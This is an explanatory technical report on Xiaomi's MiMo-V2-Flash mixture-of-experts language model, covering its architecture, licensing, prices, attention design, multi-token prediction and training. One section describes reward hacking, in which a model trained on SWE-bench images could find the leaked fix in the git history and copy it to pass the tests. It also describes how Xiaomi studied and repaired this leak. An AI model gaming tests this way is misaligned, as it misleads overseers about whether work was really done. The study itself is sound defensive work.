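# MiMo-V2-Flash: Xiaomi's Open-Weight Mixture-of-Experts Model

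## What the model is, its licence and where it could be used

MiMo-V2-Flash is a text-only large language model that Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and household electronics, released on 16 December 2025. It is designed for reasoning, programming and long tasks that involve software tools. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team developed it, and Luo Fuli, formerly of DeepSeek, is the corresponding author of its technical report. It has 309 billion parameters, of which about 15 billion are used for any one token. The team's earlier MiMo-7B, from April 2025, had 7 billion parameters in total. V2-Flash's natural rivals are the large open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi series) and Alibaba (Qwen).

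### The basic concepts

A language model works on tokens, short strings of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers in that calculation that training adjusts are called parameters. They are arranged in layers, which process the text one after another. V2-Flash has 48 layers. The model represents each token as a vector, which in V2-Flash is a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer changes that vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, such as what "it" refers to. Then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately.

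In nearly all of V2-Flash's layers, the second step uses 256 small networks, called experts, instead of one large network. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the 8 with the highest scores. This design is called mixture-of-experts (MoE). The word "expert" is slightly misleading, because the experts come to divide the work during training, without anyone assigning them subjects such as chemistry or French.

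Training starts with next-token prediction on a huge body of text, which produces a base model, and post-training then teaches that model to follow requests. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Xiaomi aimed much of this work at agents, which are models that work in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a search engine and reacting to the results. Users can also switch on or off a thinking mode, in which V2-Flash writes out reasoning before it answers.

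### What "309B total, 15B active" means

Both headline figures follow from the dimensions that the LLM-Core team published in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). An expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers. Two of them take the token's vector down to 2,048 numbers (one computes values, the other a gate that scales them), and the third takes the result back up to 4,096. One expert therefore has

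3 × 4,096 × 2,048 ≈ 25.2 million parameters.

The first layer has an ordinary "dense" feed-forward network, and the other 47 layers have 256 experts each. That makes 12,032 experts, with about 303 billion parameters in total. Each token passes through only 8 experts per layer, or 376 in all, which have about 9.5 billion parameters.

Attention adds a further 4.5 billion parameters, and the remaining components add few. In 39 of the layers, the model uses sliding window attention, in which a token can draw only on the most recent 128 tokens. The attention matrices in these layers have about 94 million parameters per layer. The other 9 layers use global attention, in which a token can draw on every earlier token, and their matrices have about 89 million parameters per layer.

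| Part of the model | Stored (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 47 layers | 302.8 | 9.5 |
| Attention in 48 layers | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Dense network in the first layer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Routers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings (by subtraction) | about 1.5 | under 1 |
| Total | 309 | 15 |

The embeddings are the tables that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token probabilities at the end. Processing a token uses only one row of the input table but all of the output table, so the embeddings' active parameter count is lower than their total.

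Attention thus accounts for about 1.5% of the parameters the model stores and nearly a third of those it uses on each token. The experts save computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different 8 experts in every layer, so the machine has to keep all 12,032 in memory. Running V2-Flash therefore requires the computation of a 15-billion-parameter model and the storage of a 309-billion-parameter one.

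Xiaomi also supplies three small multi-token prediction (MTP) modules, which predict upcoming tokens so that the main model can check several at once. Each has 0.33 billion parameters, so together they add about a billion. This is probably why the hosting company Featherless AI's listing, *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2-Flash*, gives the size as 310 billion.

### What Xiaomi released and what it kept

Xiaomi wrote in its launch post, *Introducing MiMo-V2-Flash*, "As usual, we are open-sourcing everything." It released the weights (the trained parameters) of both the finished model and the base model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The base model suits developers who want to do their own post-training. Xiaomi also published the MTP weights, without which the model would be noticeably slower for anyone who downloaded it. It contributed the inference code, which runs the trained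 model, to SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. LMSYS's *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025) announced support on the day of release.

Xiaomi's release notice, *MiMo-V2-Flash*, put the weights and inference code under the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence that software developers have used for decades. Anyone may use, alter, redistribute or sell the material, commercially or not, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. The material comes without a warranty.

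Xiaomi did not release the training data or the full training code. *MiMo*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index last updated in March 2026, lists both sets of weights as available under a recognised open-source licence. The index, a publicly funded Dutch database that tracks how open each model is, also records that Xiaomi specified the data "only on a high level" and that the code repository held no training code. The technical report names the kinds of text (web pages, books, academic papers, code) and gives the total as 27 trillion tokens. An engineer could tell from this description roughly what to collect, but nobody could use it to rebuild the corpus or to check for copyrighted books or questions from the benchmarks on which Xiaomi reports scores. Xiaomi built its reinforcement learning system on SGLang and Megatron-LM, which are both public, and described its own modifications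 in prose.

So "everything" is about right for a company that wants to run or adapt the model, but wrong for a researcher who wants to reproduce it.

### The January and February updates

Xiaomi changed the model twice in the two months after release. According to the company's dated log, Xiaomi's *Model Release*, the update of 12 January 2026 improved programming in thinking mode and the model's work inside coding tools such as Claude Code. The update of 4 February made tool calls more reliable, reduced invented facts and shortened the written reasoning. In both cases the name that developers put in their requests stayed "mimo-v2-flash". A program that called Xiaomi's service through the winter therefore got three different models under one name, and a test result from that service means little without its date. (Xiaomi's documentation index also lists a V2-Flash release note of 3 March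 2026, but the log has no entry for that day.)

Most of the evidence suggests that the updated weights never became public. Neither Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Release Note 2026/01/12* (2026) nor Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Release Note 2026/02/04* (2026) mentions a download. In March, the European index still linked only to the two original repositories, one for the finished model and one for the base. Hugging Face's *MiMo-V2-Flash*, a user's copy of Xiaomi's model card from July 2026, offers the same two downloads and reports only the December scores.

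*MiMo-V2-Flash (Feb 2026)*, an entry by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does list the February version as open-weight, under the MIT licence and on Hugging Face. But it dates that version's release to 16 December 2025, which suggests that the company copied the details from its entry for the original model. The most likely explanation is that Xiaomi released only the December model to the public and kept the two updates on its own servers.

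### Prices and hosts

Most users didn't download the model but used it through an API, an online service that runs the model on its owner's machines and charges by the token. Xiaomi's API was free at first. The company planned to end the free trial at the end of December, then extended it to 20 January 2026 in *MiMo Public Beta Free Access Extended*. On that day, Xiaomi (2026) began letting users add money to their accounts but still charged nothing. Three days later, it announced that billing would start on 26 January.

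From then on, a million input tokens cost $0.10 and a million output tokens $0.30 outside China, and ¥0.7 and ¥2.1 inside it. Input still cached from an earlier request cost a tenth of the normal input rate. This discount matters a lot for agents, because they resend their whole history at every step. A session with a million input tokens, nine-tenths of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens would cost about 5 cents: 1 cent for the uncached input, 0.9 cents for the cached input and 3 cents for the output.

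The licence allowed other companies to sell access to the model without Xiaomi's permission. Novita AI and Featherless AI both did, and customers could also reach the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. The offers differed in price and in context length, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Xiaomi's model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, but Featherless AI listed a limit of 32,768.

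### Running it on one's own hardware

In FP8, a number format that uses one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 309 gigabytes. vLLM is another open-source serving program, and its developers' guide, *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2-Flash*, recommends four Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs, or other GPUs with about 320 gigabytes of memory in total. The 320-gigabyte figure looks tight, because it leaves only some 11 gigabytes for everything except the weights, including the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse in attention. Four H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, leave about 250 gigabytes. Even with four H200s, the guide gives a maximum context of 128,000 tokens, half of what Xiaomi advertises.

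Tensor parallelism, the usual way to spread a model over several GPUs, cuts each layer's matrices into slices, one per GPU. Vultr's *MiMo V2 Flash*, the cloud provider's instructions for Nvidia B200 GPUs, notes that this works on at most four GPUs because the global attention layers have only 4 key-value heads (the units that hold the stored keys and values). Xiaomi's example for SGLang uses eight GPUs and gets around the limit by running attention as two separate groups of four.

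The model also runs on cheaper hardware, but more slowly. The model card describes a set-up with two server processors and four RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. A program named KTransformers runs the experts on the processors and reaches up to 35.7 tokens per second. This is possible because the experts make up 98% of the model's parameters, and with those in ordinary memory, the rest fits easily on the cards.

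### Retirement and successors

Novita AI offered V2-Flash on its shared service only briefly. It gave customers a week's notice on 29 May 2026 and removed the model on 5 June (Novita AI, 2026). Customers who needed that exact model, for reproducibility or because they had fine-tuned it, could still deploy it on dedicated GPUs at Novita.

Xiaomi stopped serving V2-Flash in two steps, according to its notice *Model Deprecation*. From 18 June its servers passed every request for V2-Flash to a newer model, MiMo-V2.5, and from 30 June the old name returned an error. Developers could easily miss the change during the twelve days in between, because requests still succeeded, though at MiMo-V2.5's price and with different defaults. The Chinese edition of the notice, *模型下线* ("Model retirement"), lists the changes. Thinking mode, previously off by default, was now on. The default temperature, which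 controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and the default cap on output fell from 65,536 tokens to 32,768.

OpenRouter's *MiMo-V2-Flash* shows that no provider on the marketplace has served the model since 17 July 2026, though someone may still host it elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Flash* still counts one API provider, but it lists Xiaomi's API at Xiaomi's old price, so the entry is probably out of date.

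Although the API has closed, the MIT licence still lets people who have copies of the December weights use and share them. A laboratory that published results on those weights can rerun its experiments, and a company that fine-tuned them can keep its product going. Users lost a hosted service that charged ten cents per million tokens, with no hardware to buy. The February version, which was a much better agent by Xiaomi's own measurements, seems to have disappeared too. Users had relied on Xiaomi's servers for that version, as they would with a closed model.

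Xiaomi has since released two successors of similar size. The first, MiMo-V2.5, came out on 23 April 2026 and accepts a context of a million tokens. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*, it uses V2-Flash's backbone with added encoders for images and sound. Xiaomi retired it from the API in turn on 21 October 2026, in favour of MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which had come out in September. People with their own GPUs have a wider choice, since vLLM's *MiMo (Xiaomi)* still has a set-up guide for V2-Flash, along with guides for V2.5 and a model named MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL.

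## How the attention layers and multi-token prediction make it fast

### Why memory traffic limits generation

To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them. The reading takes longer, so engineers call the process memory-bound. With a single user, the GPU reads about 15 gigabytes for each token of V2-Flash's output (15 billion active parameters at one byte each) and does about 30 billion arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition per parameter. A data-centre GPU can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but here it has only two to do, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle.

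Serving many users together helps because the GPU can read a set of weights once and apply it to everyone's tokens. It doesn't help with attention, which relies on data specific to each conversation. For every token, an attention layer computes a key, used to measure how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on to them. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them in a KV cache for each conversation, which the GPU rereads for every new token. With many long conversations in progress, reading the caches can take more memory traffic than reading the weights. A smaller cache is faster to read and leaves room for more users.

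When the model reads the prompt, it processes the tokens in parallel, so arithmetic becomes the limit on speed. According to LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, the work grows with the square of the prompt's length in a global attention layer but only linearly in a window layer. The windows therefore also shorten the wait for the first token.

### How the layers fit together

V2-Flash's first layer is global, as is every sixth layer from the 6th to the 48th. The other 39 use the 128-token window. Window layers can still pass on information from far back in the text, because once a global layer has brought a distant fact into a token's vector, they can spread it to nearby tokens.

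Each layer has 64 attention heads, which run side by side and can pick up different information. To save memory, groups of heads share keys and values. The window layers have 8 key-value heads and the global layers have 4. Each key-value head stores 192 numbers for a token's key and 128 for its value.

The cache size follows from these figures. A global layer stores 4 × 320 = 1,280 numbers for every token in the context. A window layer stores 8 × 320 = 2,560 numbers per token, but only for the last 128 tokens. For a context of N tokens, the whole model stores

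9 × 1,280 × N + 39 × 2,560 × 128 ≈ 11,520 N + 12.8 million numbers.

A model with 48 global layers of 4 key-value heads each would store 61,440 N.

| Context (tokens) | V2-Flash (numbers stored) | 48 global layers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 25 million | 63 million | 2.6 times |
| 32K | 390 million | 2.0 billion | 5.2 times |
| 256K | 3.0 billion | 16.1 billion | 5.3 times |

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims a saving of "nearly 6×". Against this baseline, the saving cannot exceed 48/9, or 5.33 times, however long the text. The team probably worked from the 5:1 ratio of window to global layers, which would give a limit of exactly 6 if the first layer weren't an extra global one. If the 39 window layers kept their 8 key-value heads but used global attention instead, the cache at 256K would be 9.6 times as large. The 5.3 figure seems the fairest, since a designer using only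 global layers would have little reason to double the heads in most of them.

### The attention sink

In ordinary attention, a head gives each token it can attend to a relevance score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head therefore has to distribute its full weight among those tokens even when none of them is useful, which will happen often when the window is only 128 tokens wide.

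The LLM-Core team's remedy, which it took from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, is an attention sink bias. This is one extra number per head, *sink*, which the model learns in training. If *a*ⱼ is the head's score for token j, then the token's weight is

*s*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / (exp(*sink*) + Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in reach. (The published formula also subtracts the largest score from every exponent. That prevents numerical overflow and doesn't change the result.) The sink takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so its share adds nothing to the output.

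If a head scores all 128 tokens at −7 and has a sink of 0, the tokens' exponentials add up to about 0.12 and the sink's is 1. The tokens together then get about 10% of the weight, and the head adds very little to the current token's vector. Without the sink, the same scores would give the tokens 100%. The sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when its window holds nothing relevant.

### What the windows did to accuracy

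To test whether attention that ignores most of the text makes a model worse, the team trained four versions of a 32-billion-parameter dense model, which has no separate experts. Each version was trained on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then on 40 billion more in sequences of 32,768, and then on examples of long-context tasks and written reasoning.

| Version | MMLU | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | MRCR | Reasoning average |
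|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All global | 57.3 | 12.3 | 49.7 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| 128-token window, no sink | 54.9 | – | – | – | – |
| 128-token window, sink | 58.3 | 17.3 | 51.2 | 34.4 | 46.3 |
| 512-token window, sink | 58.3 | 17.2 | 38.5 | 19.6 | – |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The next three columns are long-context tests. GSM-Infinite consists of arithmetic problems hidden in irrelevant text, NoLiMa consists of questions about facts that the text states in different words, and MRCR requires the model to retrieve one of several similar passages from a long conversation. The last column is the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and science.

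Without the sink, the windowed model scored 2.4 points lower on MMLU than the all-global model. The 128-token version with the sink beat the all-global model on nearly every test and tied it on RULER, another long-context benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the windowed model scored 36.9 with or without the sink, above the all-global model's 34.2.

Surprisingly, the larger window did much worse on two of the long-context tests. The team hypothesises that a 128-token window makes the window layers handle local text and the global layers handle everything distant, while a 512-token window blurs this division. The team also suggests that narrow windows act as regularisation, meaning that they keep the model from learning accidental patterns. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. The 512-token version kept up on GSM-Infinite but collapsed on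 MRCR, and a single training run that went badly during context extension could produce much the same results.

The all-global version apparently had no sink, so some of the 128-token version's lead may come from the sink rather than the windows. The test model was also very different from V2-Flash. It was trained on about a hundredth as much text, had no experts to route between and never trained on contexts beyond 32K. The team calls its exploration of architectures "preliminary". The experiment is decent evidence that narrow windows with a sink needn't hurt a model, but much weaker evidence that they improve one.

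In its launch post, Xiaomi also wrote that window attention outperformed linear attention, another family of low-compute attention methods, in "extensive" experiments. The team's published ablation doesn't include a linear-attention model, so outsiders can't check this.

### Long contexts in the full-size base model

The team also tested V2-Flash's base model on long texts, which gives more direct evidence. When the model had to find several facts planted in a long text, it scored 99.3% at 32K tokens and still 96.7% at 256K. GSM-Infinite is harder, because the model has to reason with what it finds:

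| Base model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 37.7 | 33.7 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 50.4 | 45.2 | 32.6 | 25.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.6 | 26.1 | 16.0 | 8.8 |

V2-Flash's score fell 23% as the context grew from 16K to 128K tokens, more than the "minimal" decline the team describes, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's fell 49% and Kimi-K2's fell 75%. The team attributes DeepSeek's drop to sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, a similar model without sparse attention, declined less, which gives this explanation some support. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2 uses full global attention and declined the most. Differences in training data probably matter at least as much.

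V2-Flash trailed both DeepSeek models up to 64K tokens and led at 128K by only 0.3 points. But it has less than half their total parameters, and 39 of its 48 layers are limited to 128-token attention windows, so the windows do not seem to have severely hurt its performance on long texts.

### How multi-token prediction works

The attention windows reduce the memory traffic per step, and multi-token prediction (MTP) reduces the number of steps. While the GPU reads the weights and the cache to produce one token, its idle arithmetic units could process several tokens in little extra time. The later tokens don't exist yet, so the three MTP modules predict them and the main model checks the predictions.

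Suppose the text so far ends in "the" and the modules have drafted "cat", "sat" and "down".

1. The main model processes "the", "cat", "sat" and "down" in a single pass and predicts the next token after each.
2. After "the" it predicts "cat", and after "cat" it predicts "sat". Both match the drafts, so the software accepts them.
3. After "sat" it predicts "on". The software rejects "down" and uses "on" instead. It also throws away the prediction after "down", which rested on a wrong word.
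4. Starting from "on", the three modules draft the next three tokens, and the cycle begins again.

This pass gained three tokens, two from accepted drafts and one from the main model's correction. With three drafts, a pass can gain one to four tokens. The acceptance length is the average number of tokens gained per pass. Every token in the output matches the main model's own prediction, so a bad draft wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse.

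The modules have to be quick, or drafting would use up the time that checking saves. Each one has a small dense network instead of 256 experts, and its attention has a 128-token window. The team trained only one module during pre-training, then made copies of it and trained them together in post-training. Each module works from the main model's internal vector as well as from the latest token, so it can use much of what the large model has already worked out. (The team also used MTP to speed up reinforcement learning.)

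How often the drafts succeed depends on how predictable the text is. The team measured this with cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Across its benchmarks, acceptance length *y* followed cross-entropy *x* closely (R² = 0.995):

*y* = 4(1 − 0.58*x*^0.58)

At *x* = 0.05 the formula gives about 3.6 tokens per pass, and at *x* = 0.3 about 2.85. Code for web pages, which is full of repeated tags and brackets, reached about 3.6, the highest the team reports. MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, was towards the low end. MTP therefore speeds up code generation more than answers to hard exam questions.

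### From accepted tokens to actual speed

An acceptance length of 3.6 made generation at most 2.56 times faster in the team's tests, because drafting and checking take time too. With prompts of 16K tokens and outputs of 1K, speedups ranged from 1.82 times at an acceptance length of 2.8 to 2.70 times at 3.8. The 2.70 figure is a little theoretical, since none of the team's benchmarks had an acceptance length much above 3.6. Dividing acceptance length by speedup shows that a pass with MTP took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as one without. Speedups were largest at 96 simultaneous requests per node and smaller at 48 and 128.

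The gain also depends on the hardware. LMSYS warns that drafting too many tokens can lower total output on chips with less computing power relative to their memory speed, such as Nvidia's H20. On AMD's MI355X, speculative decoding (the general name for this draft-and-check method) was still unfinished, according to SGLang's documentation.

Xiaomi's publicity gives different figures for the speedup. The launch post claims "2.0–2.6×" for acceptance lengths of 2.8 to 3.6, which matches the measurements at the most favourable number of requests. The announcement on Xiaomi's developer platform raises this to "2.5×–3.7×" and calls it a "real-world speedup", and the company's change log repeats that range. Xiaomi's model card says that MTP "triples" output speed. The measurements support only the launch post's range. A pass can gain at most four tokens, so a speedup of 3.7 would require almost perfect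 drafts and almost no overhead. The range from 2.5 to 3.7 looks more like acceptance lengths relabelled as speedups, although the team didn't report results for very small batches, which might do better.

Xiaomi also advertised 150 tokens per second. LMSYS reported the same speed per request on Nvidia H200s, with 16 requests in each of two groups of GPUs and prompts of up to 64K tokens. The speed held up at 64K, which is a good sign for the window layers. But the test used Xiaomi's own version of SGLang, with optimisations that weren't yet in the public version, and had an acceptance length of 3.6. At that length, 150 tokens per second takes about 42 passes per second. At the same rate, less predictable text with an acceptance length of 2.85 would be generated at about 119 tokens per second.

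That is close to what users saw. On LMSpeed, a site that collects speed tests from its users, 40 tests of Xiaomi's own service averaged 116 tokens per second, with 1.1 seconds to the first token. The figures for three other services were between 85 and 102, two of them based on only five tests each. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* gives a higher figure, 162.6 tokens per second with thinking mode off, against 113.7 for DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash, but doesn't explain the method. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* defines output speed as tokens received per second after the first chunk arrives, but has no figure for V2-Flash.

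So 150 tokens per second was achievable, but many users probably got somewhat less. The wait for an answer also depends just as much on how many tokens the model generates, which tokens per second doesn't measure.

### When the serving software lost the savings

The cache calculation above assumes that the software discards keys and values once they leave the window. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (May 2026) reports that the software didn't do this when the company launched its API on SGLang 0.5.5. That version managed the cache as a single pool of memory with the same number of slots for every layer. Since the global layers needed a slot for every token, the window layers got one too, and the software stored the full cache.

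For V2-Flash, this would have taken more cache space than having no windows. Its window layers have twice as many key-value heads as its global ones, so a full cache takes 111,360 numbers per token, 1.8 times as many as the all-global model in the comparison above. The engineers also warn that a poor cache implementation can make this kind of design more expensive to run.

They fixed the problem by splitting the cache into two pools, one that keeps every token for the global layers and one that keeps only the tokens in the window for the window layers. A server can normally reuse one request's cache for another that begins with the same text. With two pools, however, the software may have deleted the window layers' entries while the global layers' entries remain, and the model would then read invalid data. The software therefore now allows reuse only up to a point where the preceding 128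 tokens are still in the window pool. Xiaomi reports that the change increased the cache's effective capacity about fivefold on the machines that generate output.

The servers didn't run the MTP modules while processing the prompt, so the modules started each answer without valid cache entries, and the main model rejected most of their drafts for the first 128 tokens. This affected agents most, because many of their outputs are short tool calls that finish within about that length. After this was fixed, the speedup reached 2.3 times over the first 128 tokens and 1.5 times over the next 128.

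These improvements come from the V2.5 series. The smaller V2.5 should behave much like V2-Flash, since Xiaomi built it on the same backbone. The larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro has six window layers for each global one. The engineers don't date the fixes, so it is unclear how many reached V2-Flash users before Xiaomi retired the model in June.

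## How it was trained on coding tasks and by specialist teachers

Xiaomi pre-trained the V2-Flash base model on 27 trillion tokens in three stages. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the first 22 trillion were a general mix of text, in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. For the next 4 trillion, the team raised the share of code and added about 5% synthetic reasoning data. For the last trillion, it extended the context to 256,000 tokens and included more documents whose distant parts depend on each other.

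Besides ordinary source files, the code data included whole repositories, bug reports, proposed changes and the histories of past edits. This material resembles the work that the model would later do as a coding agent. Even before post-training, the base model fixed 30.8% of the bugs in a version of SWE-bench that gives the model three worked examples and doesn't let it act as an agent. (SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, and a fix counts if hidden tests pass.)

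### The three stages of post-training

When developers train one model on many skills, improving one skill often weakens another. Xiaomi addresses this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which trains the skills separately and then combines them.

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on millions of example answers, with and without thinking mode. Xiaomi's own specialised models had written the answers.
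2. It trained separate teachers for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, mostly by reinforcement learning.
3. The fine-tuned model from the first stage became the student and learned from all the teachers.

During the first stage, the team tracked the number of parameters with a gradient of zero, which got no signal to change from a training step. A rising number meant that work was being spread unevenly among the experts, and a falling number meant that the model was overfitting its training examples.

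### Training the agents

Much of the second stage went into agents. The team built these tasks for them:

| Agent | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90,000 | Real | Real |
| Code | 30,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| Search | 150,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

Most of the code tasks came from GitHub issues. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and earns a reward if the project's unit tests pass. It has three tools: a command line, a text-replacement command and a command to finish. The instructions are minimal and prescribe no workflow, so the model has to learn good habits on its own, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it.

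Each task needs a working copy of the project with all the software it depends on. Xiaomi automated this setup, which succeeded 70% of the time across eight programming languages. It packaged the results as containers, which are isolated environments that a server can start and discard, and its cluster ran more than 10,000 of them at once.

The team turned questions from Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange into command-line tasks, each with its own tests. These seem to be the 30,000 synthetic code tasks, since the team gives the same number for both.

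Unit tests can't check whether a web page looks right, so for web development the software opened each generated page in a browser and recorded a video. A vision model then scored the page's appearance and behaviour. The team found that the vision model hallucinated fewer details when it scored videos than when it scored screenshots.

The team wrote search questions by starting from a person or thing, linking it to a chain of further facts and obscuring some of the details. Longer chains made the questions harder. The general tool tasks took place in invented applications, where some tool calls needed the output of earlier ones and others depended on a hidden state that the model had to infer.

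The team reports that reinforcement learning on about 120,000 code environments improved the model's SWE-bench scores and its results in mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. Since this run trained only on code, the other gains seem to have carried over from coding. But the team published no comparison with an equally long run on another subject, such as mathematics, so it isn't clear that coding tasks are especially good at producing gains in other areas.

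### The answers left in the test images

A model rewarded for passing tests may find ways to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. SWE-bench supplies each task as an image, a packaged copy of a project from before the bug was fixed. But in the official images, the later fix was still in the project's version history, where a model could find it with a command such as `git log --all` and copy it.

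Xiaomi's team studied this by running reinforcement learning on the faulty images with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, not V2-Flash, and published a curve of the number of suspicious commands in the transcripts. For V2-Flash, the team says it evaluated on the newest official images, applied the same repair to its own training images and "repeatedly" confirmed that the model showed no reward hacking. It gives no figures, although it could have produced them with the keyword count it used on Qwen3-32B.

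The repair is more reassuring than the monitoring because the model can't find a fix that isn't in the image, even with unusual commands that a keyword count would miss. If the team repaired the images as it describes, this leak shouldn't have inflated V2-Flash's scores.

### Replaying the experts' choices

In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another calculates the updates. When two experts have nearly equal scores, tiny rounding differences between the programs can make the router choose a different expert in each, so training may adjust experts that weren't used to produce the answer. Rollout Routing Replay (R3) prevents this by recording which experts the first program used and making the second use the same ones.

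*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller MoE model. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Without replay, training on software tasks collapsed after about 90 steps, with a best score of 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified. With replay, training stayed stable and the model reached 38.6%, though training was about 3% slower.

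*Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, found that replay reduced the mismatch between the two programs by about 38%, but rewards rose equally fast with and without it. Replay therefore seems to help mainly by preventing collapse, and it may add little to a run that wasn't going to collapse.

### How the student learns from the teachers

In the third stage, the student attempts a task and the software passes the attempt to the teacher for that subject. The teacher writes nothing. It only calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. Each token then gets a score, called its advantage:

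advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × outcome advantage

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The first term is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ +1.10 (using natural logarithms), so the student becomes more likely to choose that token. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the term is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.30, which pushes the student strongly away from that token. When both models give a token the same probability, the term is zero.

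The second term depends on the result of the whole attempt, such as whether the code passed its tests, and α sets its weight. If the weighted term were +0.5 for a successful attempt, the two scores above would become +1.60 and −1.80. This term lets the training reward the student for improving on its teacher, instead of only for agreeing with it.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. A student that copied its teachers' answers would see only situations its teachers get into, and might not know how to recover from its own mistakes. Xiaomi's team cites *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines that compares these training methods to ways of learning chess. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing alone and finding out only whether you won. Copying answers is like watching a grandmaster. On-policy distillation is like having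 a coach who grades every move you make.

### Whether the student kept the teachers' skills

The technical report claims that MOPD "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". Its own results don't fully support this:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher (type) | Student after | Gap to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 | +0.2 |
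| HMMT Feb. 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 (RL) | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 (RL) | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 (RL) | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 | −6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 84.7 | 84.7 (itself) | 84.9 | +0.2 |
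| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 (itself) | 84.3 | −0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.2 | 21.2 (itself) | 22.1 | +0.9 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 | +4.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 | −3.9 |

RL means reinforcement learning, and SFT means supervised fine-tuning on example answers. "Itself" means that no teacher beat the student as it was before distillation.

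The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests. Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the 0.8 points lost on SWE-bench Verified amount to four of its 500 bugs. The claim is roughly true for mathematics, coding and tool use.

After MOPD, the student gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points that separated it from its teacher on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. It also got worse at creative writing, the kind of trade-off MOPD was supposed to avoid.

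The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in the table that came from supervised fine-tuning, which may explain the poor result. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that MOPD can have difficulty recovering some skills when the teachers have gone through different kinds of post-training. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *MOPD*, a later paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, when they replaced the mathematics teacher of a 30-billion-parameter student with a much larger and stronger Qwen model of different origin. The student scored 54.5 on AIME 2026 before distillation. The original teacher raised its score to 65.3, but the Qwen teacher lowered it to 51.6, and to 0.4 with another version of the training formula. A teacher has to be similar enough to the student for its scores to be useful, so a developer can't simply use the strongest model available.

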